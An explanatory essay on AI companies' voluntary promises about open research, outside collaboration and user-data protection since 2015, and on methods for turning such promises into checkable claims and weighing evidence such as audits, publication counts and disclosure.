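# Company claims of responsible AI research through openness and collaboration, and how to assess them

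## What AI companies have promised about open research and user data

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have promised since at least 2015 to do their research openly, work with people outside the company and protect the people whose data they hold. Most of these assurances are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required. They appear in companies' founding announcements, industry bodies' principles and lists that governments negotiated with groups of companies. Most come from developers, the companies that train AI models, rather than companies that only use them.

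### The founding texts of 2015 and 2016

OpenAI began as a non-profit research company. In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It also said it would "freely collaborate" with people at many institutions and expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technology.

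The research group encouraged publication in its announcement but did not require it or promise to release every model or dataset, which left room for discretion. The announcement did not cover user data, which is unsurprising for a group with no product.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, on the day it was published. In that copy, the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". "Safely" was the announcement's only reservation about how widely to share AI, so anyone who quotes the sentence should say which copy they used.

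The second founding text came from much larger companies on 28 September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on AI. DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman presented it as a forum for open discussion and, in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each of the five companies took one seat on a ten-member board and left the rest to academics and non-profits. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

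Members of the Partnership "endeavor to uphold" eight principles, which the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page sets out. Four of them bear on openness and data:

- The third promises open research and discussion about what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law.
- The fourth holds that AI research needs to be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders".
- The sixth includes "working to protect the privacy and security of individuals".
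- The eighth speaks of a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The third tenet covers only research on the consequences of AI, so a company could keep its technical advances secret and still honour it. The founding press release went a little further. Hager's *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* quotes a passage from it in which members would "publish research under an open license" in areas that included ethics, privacy, and the reliability and robustness of the technology.

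The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still refers to these tenets as its guide. The organisation's partners still include all the founding companies (Facebook is now Meta), along with OpenAI. Corporate money made up 53% of its revenue.

### What companies later promised governments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported the agreement on 21 July and noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments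 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies undertook to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack models before release in search of dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming;
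2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased models against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. let people tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

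Openness no longer meant what it had in OpenAI's announcement. The companies promised to report on finished models, but not to publish the science behind them. They promised to include even safety results only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Only the seventh of the eight commitments mentions privacy. In it, the companies promise research and a general effort at "advancing privacy". None of the eight limits what a company may do with what people type into its products.

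Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models never passed that level could therefore sign and take on few obligations. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Researchers have since scored the signatories using indicators, narrow questions that usually have a yes-or-no answer.

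The next large set came out of an international summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twenty companies in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adding 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

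Each company newly committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set rules for testing the company's models for severe risks and acting on the results, and it had to specify the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, commits companies to "public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies themselves decide when that exception applies. They should still share what they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.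 They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. The document does not mention user data.

### Four different promises

A phrase like "open and responsible research" can cover at least four undertakings, and a company may keep one while neglecting another.

Publishing research means giving other scientists the methods, results and code they need to check a finding or build on it. This differs from publishing a system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A system card can describe in detail how a model behaves without explaining how the developer made it.

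**Releasing models** means making the models themselves available. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. (Some official definitions are narrower. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a US government agency, limits the term to models with at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities, but acknowledges that others use it more broadly.) The model weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, regardless of what else the developer withholds. An open-source AI system must also come with the parts and rights people need to use, study, change and share it, though people disagree about which parts those are. Critics accuse a company of open-washing when it calls a system open but withholds what others would need to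 scrutinize or reuse it.

**Working with outsiders** can mean anything from writing joint papers to allowing inspections. Two rival developers that share safety advice are collaborating, but neither is holding the other to account. An outside evaluator usually does that. This is a person or organization not on the developer's payroll that tests its models or examines its conduct.

**Protecting user data** means protecting what people type, upload or generate when they use a product, and the records the company keeps about them. This protection depends largely on the retention period, or how long the company keeps the data before deleting it. User data differs from the personal information that developers collect from the web to train models, although a company may also train on what its users type. The Partnership's tenet on "individuals" is broad enough to cover both.

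Set side by side, the four texts cover these undertakings very unevenly.

| | Publishing research | Releasing models | Working with outsiders | Protecting user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Encourages papers, posts and code; shares patents | No specific promise | Free collaboration across institutions | Nothing |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Open research on the implications of AI | Nothing | Engagement with stakeholders and accountability to them | Work to protect individuals' privacy and security |
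| White House, 2023 | Reports on new models; research on societal risks | Guard unreleased weights | Outside red-teaming, information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws | Research on privacy; "advancing privacy" |
| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework; transparency with exceptions | No release above the risk limit; guard unreleased weights | Details for trusted actors; explain any outside role | Nothing |

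These promises can also conflict. Open training data helps researchers find out what went into a model, but it may expose the people in it. In April 2023 a group of researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a collection of links to 12.8 billion web images with their captions, along with a download script that blurs faces by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reported finding credit card and passport numbers in the collection. It estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés and that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. The release also marks where the software found each face so that the script can blur it, but anyone can use those marks to locate the faces.

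CommonPool was an academic project built from public web pages, so this was not a company leaking its users' data. The problem would be worse with private conversations. But keeping datasets secret is not a simple solution, because outsiders then cannot check what they contain. Hong and colleagues could count the résumés only because the dataset was public, and they note that companies often do not disclose their training data. However, by the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times, and correcting the original does not correct the copies they already have.

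### Why companies make such promises, and why they may retreat

OpenAI co-founder and research director Ilya Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for openness in an email to Elon Musk, then co-chair, on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", according to the text on Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such correspondence. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued over its founding promises, to show that "open" never meant giving everything away. OpenAI selected the exchange from its own files while it was a party to the lawsuit, and readers of the 2015 announcement could not have known of it.

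Trust is another motive. At the launch of the Partnership on AI, Amazon's Ralf Herbrich said the partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society", and Parloff thought it aimed at least partly to defuse public fears of AI. Companies may also want shared standards, since a firm that tests carefully loses less ground if its rivals must do the same. In a comment that the UK government published with the Seoul commitments, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said he expected the commitments to speed up such standards.

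It is harder to establish whether companies also hope to head off regulation. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) reported that the Partnership's founders said it would not lobby, but that Microsoft's Eric Horvitz suggested its research might show regulators where rules were appropriate. In 2023 Microsoft went beyond the White House list and backed licences for highly capable models. This support may have been self-interested, since O'Brien and Miller reported fears among smaller competitors that costly rules would favour the leaders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that legislation now uses the companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a point of reference, so a developer that writes one early may influence the rules it later has to follow.

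The reasons for retreating from openness date from around the time of the promises. In November 2015, before OpenAI's public launch, Sam Altman, who would chair it jointly with Musk, proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published his email, among others, in the December after Musk sued. In January 2016, Sutskever raised the risk of misuse. He warned that if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe one.

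Concerns about competition and security soon added to those about misuse. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which would take a lot of capital. The same month Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and said this was perhaps another reason to change course. A company may publish less because it fears theft, misuse or a faster rival, and outsiders can't easily tell which fear led to the decision.

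## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

Companies word many of their promises so loosely that no event would clearly break them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) considered this vagueness perhaps the most serious obstacle to assessing what AI developers say about themselves. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence can support or count against. One of their examples of a company claim is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an inspector could check by comparing the company's data use with the protocols. Another is a general promise to act in line with society's interests, which is too vague to check this way.

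### Six steps before looking for evidence

An assessor can do much of the work of making a promise checkable using only its text. In its *Progress Report* on responsible AI (February 2026), Google promised to set up its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026. Several of the steps below use this promise as an example.

1. Save a dated copy of the text, and look for another copy that the company does not control. Fortune (2015) quoted OpenAI's promise about publishing on the day of the launch, and the wording matches OpenAI's page today.
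2. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. OpenAI's sentence combines a claim about publishing with one about patents.
3. Sort each claim as a statement of fact, a standing practice, a dated promise or an aspiration.
4. Write down who must do what, by when and for which products. Google must establish a laboratory for materials science, fully integrated with its Gemini models, by 31 December 2026.
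5. List the exceptions, including short ones in brackets.
6. State in advance what would confirm the claim and what would refute it. "Establish" could mean signing a lease, opening the doors or running a first experiment. An assessor who chooses only after seeing the result can make Google pass or fail at will.

Google's report contains all four types of claim. It states as a fact that one of its red teams "completed over 350 exercises" in 2025. "We also publish model cards" describes a standing practice, which could lapse, so someone has to check it again with each release. The laboratory is a promise with a deadline. Google's aim of being "bold" and "responsible" is an aspiration, and no date or event would show that the company had missed it.

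Precise claims can still be hard to check. Nobody outside Google can count the 350 exercises, and an exercise could last an hour or a month. The foreword also describes embedding provenance signals, which identify content as AI-made, into "every synthetic output". One unmarked output would disprove that claim, and an assessor could look for one by generating samples and running them through Google's detector for its own watermarks. But a negative result might mean only that the detector missed the watermark. Google probably meant something narrower than "every", because a one-word answer has hardly any room for a hidden watermark.

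### Three promises, word by word

The Partnership on AI's tenet on privacy reads "Working to protect the privacy and security of individuals". "Working" describes effort, so a company with one employee on a privacy project would satisfy it, even after a serious leak. "Protect" doesn't specify whether the threat is a hacker or the company itself. "Individuals" could mean customers, or anyone whose photograph is in a training set. The tenet also doesn't specify a product, date or measure.

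The surrounding text weakens the privacy tenet further. Members "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, and this one says they "will work to" address the challenges of AI by "working to protect" people. All three phrases promise only effort. The same list uses firmer language elsewhere, including "ensuring" that AI technology is robust and "opposing" uses that would violate human rights. To show that a member had clearly broken the privacy tenet, someone would have to prove that it had made no effort at all or had deliberately worked against people's privacy.

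To test a tenet, an assessor has to add narrower claims. Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method from aviation and the nuclear industry that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that a company protects its users' privacy. A supporting claim might be that it erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with server records as evidence. The argument explains why erasing chats protects privacy. Critics may dispute this argument, since the company could have trained a model on the chat before erasing it. Because the assessor chose the 30-day limit, a company that misses it has failed a reasonable test but has not broken the tenet.

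OpenAI's 2015 sentence has more parts that could fail:

- "Researchers" has no stated exceptions, but the sentence doesn't say how much of their work it covers.
- "Will be strongly encouraged" is about how managers treat staff. Promotion criteria or staff testimony could confirm it, and a standing order to keep results secret would refute it. Outsiders rarely see either.
- "Papers, blog posts, or code" lets a short post count as much as a full paper.
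- "Our patents (if any)" has no force if OpenAI owns none. If it does own some, "shared with the world" has to mean permission to use them, since patent offices publish the text anyway. A search of patent registers and licence terms could settle this.

The patent clause is therefore the easiest part to test, although people usually remember the part about publishing. A fall in the number of papers would be some evidence that researchers were not encouraged to publish, but it would not prove this, because researchers can ignore encouragement. The claim "We publish at top machine learning conferences", from an early, undated OpenAI mission statement written when the company had 60 full-time staff, is easier to check because anyone can look through the proceedings.

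The third example is from Google, which says "We also publish model cards and other reports" and describes their contents as the "essential" facts about how it made a model, what the model does and what people should use it for. An assessor can list the models Google released in a year, look for a card for each, compare the card's date with the model's release date, and see whether the card covers those three subjects. But Google doesn't specify "every model" or "before release" here, so a few cards a year would make the statement true. The assessor would also have to judge whether the information is "essential".

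A stricter version of the claim would be that Google publishes a card no later than the day customers can first use a model. One late card would refute it. Google did not promise this in the sentence, so a fair assessment would report the result for each version of the claim separately.

### The case for broad principles

Companies have a respectable reason for wording their promises broadly, since no one can foresee every case. The Partnership's tenet dates from 2016, and a rule that listed the products and data of that year might well have missed conversations with chatbots. The tenet's word "individuals" covers them, so an employee who objects to a new use of those conversations can cite it. Detailed rules also encourage people to follow the wording and ignore the purpose. Google makes a similar case when it says that its governance must remain "as dynamic as the technology itself". Brundage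 and colleagues conceded in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified.

The drawback of a broad principle is that the company decides what the principle requires, often after it has acted. US financial regulation has had a related problem. The PCAOB (2025), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, described its requirements for certain electronic evidence as "principles-based and scalable based on risk". After commenters asked how to apply them, it issued guidance with examples. AI companies could similarly keep the broad principle and publish specific promises under it for each product. Until they do, the principle may guide staff well, but outsiders have little reason to credit the company with keeping it.

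### How much a piece of evidence counts

Evidence supports a promise only so far as it is likelier when the company keeps the promise than when it breaks it. The rule for updating a belief is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if kept ÷ probability if broken)

In a hypothetical example, a company says in a blog post that it is keeping its promise. Suppose a company that is keeping its promise would publish such a post 95% of the time, and one that is breaking it 90% of the time. The post is then about 1.06 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.90) if the company is keeping its promise. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of that should move to about 51%.

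Now suppose auditors examine the company and it cannot veto their report. They often lack the access to be sure, so they clearly confirm the promise in only 50% of cases where the company is keeping it. They also confirm it in 10% of cases where the company is not. The ratio is 5, so a clear confirmation should move the same reader from 50% to about 83%.

About thirty blog posts would match that audit if each were independent of the others, but posts from one press office are not. Similarly, under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, auditors of company accounts cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type.

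A veto over publication would make a favourable audit much weaker evidence. If the company could commission five such audits and publish only the most favourable, it would have a confirmation to show about 97% of the time when keeping the promise and 41% of the time when breaking it. The ratio would fall from 5 to about 2.4, even though the published report might look the same.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real company, but writing down rough estimates makes an assessor consider how often a company that had broken its promise would produce the same evidence.

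### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists who study when words alone should persuade call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm choosing between a demanding and an undemanding job for a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

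Talk can carry some information when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case and finds that an informed sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Farrell and Rabin explain that this can work because, when only a few broad messages are available, every possible exaggeration may be too large to tempt the sender. Vague wording is therefore not always a sign of evasion.

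The same promise can be more credible to one audience than another. Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email gave recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to be open. Researchers who wanted to publish could leave if they found that the company had misled them, so OpenAI had a reason to be truthful with them that did not apply to the general public.

When interests conflict, a costly action may persuade people where words do not, but only if it is worth the cost to those whose claim is true and not to those whose claim is false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. A given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much as the other. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If that education costs the less productive workers 1.5, they would keep only 0.5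 of the higher wage, so they do better without it. It costs the more productive workers 0.75, which leaves them 1.25, so they get it, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If it cost the less productive workers only 0.8, both groups would get it, and the employer could not use it to distinguish them.

Expense alone proves little about an AI company's honesty, because a large publicity campaign costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one. Letting auditors publish without the company's approval is better evidence, because exposure is more dangerous to a company with something to hide. Even so, an honest company might refuse because it fears leaks or an unfair report.

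CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and counted public commitments among its costly signals, reasoning that a company suffers if it backs down. That is true only if someone notices and objects. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms with carbon targets that ended in 2020. Announcing a target improved firms' media coverage and environmental ratings, but missing one brought no significant reaction from the stock market, the media or the rating agencies. If AI promises work the same way, a company can gain from making one and lose little by breaking it, so the promise reveals little about what the company will do.

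### Ranking sources of evidence

These ideas suggest a rough order, from weakest to strongest.

| Source | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | A blog post on openness | A company that broke its promise might write the same |
| Company document | Publication rules, a privacy policy | Staff may not follow it |
| Artefact anyone can inspect | A paper, code, downloadable weights | The company chose what to release |
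| Outside test | An audit, an experiment by researchers | The company may limit access or publication |
| Sworn or regulatory record | Testimony, a compulsory filing | It covers only what someone asked, and may come years late |

Sworn testimony and compulsory filings rank highest because lying in them can bring legal penalties. A lawsuit's allegations do not belong in that row because they are one side's account until proven. The rest of the order broadly follows the PCAOB's standard, which ranks independent sources above internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. Under that standard, questioning a company's staff is also not enough by itself.

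Outside tests vary widely in strength. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and largely take the company's statements at face value. They can find glaring faults, but not a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At the second, which takes months, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud. The third, a multiyear engagement with full access, should expose most concealment, including major hidden training runs. The fourth is meant to catch even determined deception and fairly small hidden runs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. They estimated that the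 first would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more.

A company's account of an outside test still belongs in the top row of the table. Google, for example, says that scrutiny by evaluators such as Apollo Research "validates" that its models adhere to its safety practices. A report that the evaluators published themselves would count for more.

The order also depends on the claim. Being able to download a model's weights confirms that the company released them, but it doesn't show whether the company deletes its users' chats. A company's admission that it broke a promise is strong evidence, even though it is a company statement, because companies rarely admit to breaking promises they kept.

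### What to make of silence

Often a company publishes nothing about whether it kept its promise. Some assessors count this as failure, arguing that the company holds the records and a neutral score would reward it for hiding them. Economic theory partly supports this view. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of models, begun in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If proof is free and everyone knows the companies have it, those with the best records will show them. The next best will then do the same to avoid being taken for worse, and eventually only the worst will stay silent.

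Others treat silence as unknown, because a company may have the same reason to keep quiet whatever the truth. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and earns most if the firm hires her as a manager before she reveals it. She prefers to keep quiet whichever task it is, so the firm can't infer the answer from her silence. AI companies can be in a similar position when proof would expose trade secrets or security measures. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, accept in their 2026 paper that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

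The carbon targets give some idea of how often firms that don't report an outcome have failed. Jiang and colleagues found that 633 firms met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 never reported the outcome. Among the silent firms whose results they could calculate, 63.2% would have missed. If that share held for all 320, about 70% of the firms that missed their targets went silent, compared with about 16% of those that met them. But more than a third of the silent firms would have succeeded, and some had apparently replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. AI developers may also have stronger reasons for secrecy than firms reporting emissions.

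An assessor should record "not disclosed" separately from "kept" and "broken", and say whether the lack of disclosure suggests that the promise was kept or broken. The exception is a promise to disclose. A company that promised to publish a report by a certain date and published nothing broke that promise, whatever the report would have contained. Anyone who adds results into a score, as researchers did with 30 indicators for the White House commitments, has to decide how many points to give for "not disclosed".

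An assessor who names only the companies that admit missing their targets gives the others a reason to keep quiet. Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had openly admitted the failure in their own reports.

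## Checking whether a company publishes its research

Papers are public and carry dates and authors' names, so outsiders can check a promise to publish more easily than most others. The check has four steps:

1. Count the company's papers by year and topic.
2. Adjust for papers it wrote jointly with others.
3. See whether code and data come with them.
4. Look for what is missing, such as neglected topics or results that staff say the company held back.

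### Deciding whose paper it is

Researchers have several ways of assigning a joint paper to a company, so they may differ on whether to count a paper as a company's when two of its ten authors work there and neither is listed first or last.

- Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, would count it as an industry paper, because at least one author works in industry.
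- Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, would credit the company with 0.2 of a paper. This is known as fractional authorship.
- John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, would not count it. He and his team examined 317 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion and included only papers with a company researcher as first or last author, according to a report quoted on the blog Roughly Daily.
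- Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, would class it as "mixed", separate from papers by industry alone.
- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, would ignore where the authors work and count it only if it acknowledged money from a company.

Fractional authorship is the best measure for checking a company's promise to publish. Under Coakley and colleagues' rule, a company could stop writing its own papers, contribute one author to each of many university projects, and appear to publish more than before.

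The assessor also has to decide which units to count as part of the company. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft led in publications and citations from 2010 to 2023, but it treats DeepMind as separate from Google. Strauss and colleagues combine them, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

Databases have gaps too. OpenAlex, the free catalogue of research that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They also noticed that their data lacked the final version of a well-known OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI work they included had 17,709 citations in total, so the omission greatly distorts a count of citations, although it hardly affects a count of papers.

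### What the counts show

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They divided credit for the papers and attributed 969 to Google DeepMind, 369 to Microsoft, 64 each to Meta and OpenAI, and 62 to Anthropic. Meta's figure is probably too low, because they did not collect papers from its website.

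They found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have begun to hold papers back. But output also fell notably at three of the universities, which have less reason to hide results from competitors, so part of the fall may come from the data. For instance, OpenAlex may have been slow to add recent papers.

Maganur and Kejriwal gathered papers from the AI section of arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. They found 21,847 from 2023, 33,061 from 2024 and 44,832 from 2025, an increase of 51% and then 36%. Papers written only by industry authors grew by about 105% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so their share of the total rose and then fell. Companies as a group did not stop posting papers, but these figures cover firms of every kind, so growth among small firms could hide a decline among the leading developers.

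Industry's share of papers at the top conferences has fallen. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers from ten conferences and found that the share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data. They suspect that companies are moving to preprints and their own websites, where Meta and OpenAI published their reports on the LLaMA and GPT-4 models. A company that does this is still publishing, but without review by independent experts.

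A small fall in company-funded papers could matter more than an equal fall in other papers, because company-funded papers are more often highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

None of these counts covers 2026, and the only one with separate figures for the leading developers stops in March 2025. Anyone who wants to know what a particular company has published since then will have to count its papers, using both its website and a database.

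### Whether code and data come with the paper

A paper without code or data may announce a result that nobody else can check. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each empirical paper, they recorded whether it had:

- pseudocode (an outline of the method in near-ordinary language);
- open code;
- open datasets;
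- an account of how the authors split the data for training and testing;
- details of the hardware;
- details of the software, with version numbers;
- the settings of the experiment.

The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The improvement was especially large among papers with industry authors. Academic papers usually had better documentation until 2017, but industry-affiliated papers did from 2018.

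Industry's papers may have become better documented because companies grew choosier about what they publish, rather than more open. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, half of them with code. If it stops publishing 40 of the papers without code, the share with code rises from 50% to 83%, even though the company releases no more code than before. Coakley and colleagues consider something like this possible, since industry's share of papers fell as its documentation improved. Companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

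The measure of open code is also loose, because a paper passes if it mentions a link, even if the link is dead or the code is incomplete. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code of 601 computer science papers, which worked for only 48.3%. The problem is not limited to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites research showing that the code academics share is mostly poorly maintained and often does not work.

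Coakley and colleagues went on to estimate how many papers other researchers could reproduce. They did not rerun any experiments. Instead, they borrowed two success rates from an earlier study, which had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data and 33% of those with open data only. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, so the estimate is:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

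By this method, about 64% of papers were reproducible in 2024, up from 28% in 2014. (The share of papers with both code and data is also 64%, by coincidence.) The remaining 9% of papers used private data, and the method in effect counts them all as impossible to reproduce. Excluding them from the total would raise the estimate to 70%.

The two borrowed rates are the weak point because they come from small samples: 6 of 7 papers with code and data, and 5 of 15 with only data. If one more of the seven had failed, the estimate for 2024 would drop to about 55%. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a standard method for small samples, are 49% to 97% for the first rate and 15% to 58% for the second. The formula gives 35% with both low ends and 78% with both high ends. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The increase in sharing is much better established because it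 comes from tens of thousands of papers.

A better way to check a single company is to pick 20 of its papers at random and try to run their code. Even when the code works, outside researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment that needs a private model or more computing power than a university can afford.

### Topics a company does not write about

A company can publish many papers and still avoid subjects that might embarrass it. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers they studied as safety or reliability research. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to high-stakes uses and problems of AI products, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The search matched 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After adjusting for authorship, companies had nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation,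 while universities had 53 on each.

The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and the figures are rough. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and Strauss and colleagues give two adjusted totals for the companies' papers, 1,527 and 1,272. With the lower totals for both groups, the shares would be about 5% and 7%. Universities hardly wrote about these subjects either, but that is more excusable because companies own the records of how people use AI products and rarely let outsiders study them.

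If a company has published nothing on a topic, it may never have studied it, or it may have studied it and withheld the results. System cards can help show which. If a card reports tests of how persuasive a model is but no paper describes the research, the company has at least studied the subject, and the assessor can ask for the methods and full results.

Companies sometimes leave out the description of the model itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the training code, dataset size, number of parameters or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

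### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

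Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that publishing had become especially difficult for work that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Both the staff's account and the reply could be true, since a company can publish hundreds of harmless papers while delaying the few that matter most to its rivals.

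An annual count of papers would not easily reveal such an embargo. Suppose a company finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and, from January, delays all of them by six months. It would publish 50 that year and 100 every year after. A lasting fall would suggest that the company was dropping papers or doing less publishable research. To find delays, an assessor could compare each paper's publication date with the release dates of the models it covers. If a company's papers are regularly about models it replaced months earlier, the company may be delaying publication.

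A company may also publish less because it has moved scientists to product work, even if it isn't blocking papers. Strauss and colleagues thought DeepMind's falling output probably reflected its move from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models, as well as possible secrecy. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold2 paper over the previous year, some of them to Gemini projects. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of the laboratory's best-known scientific achievements.

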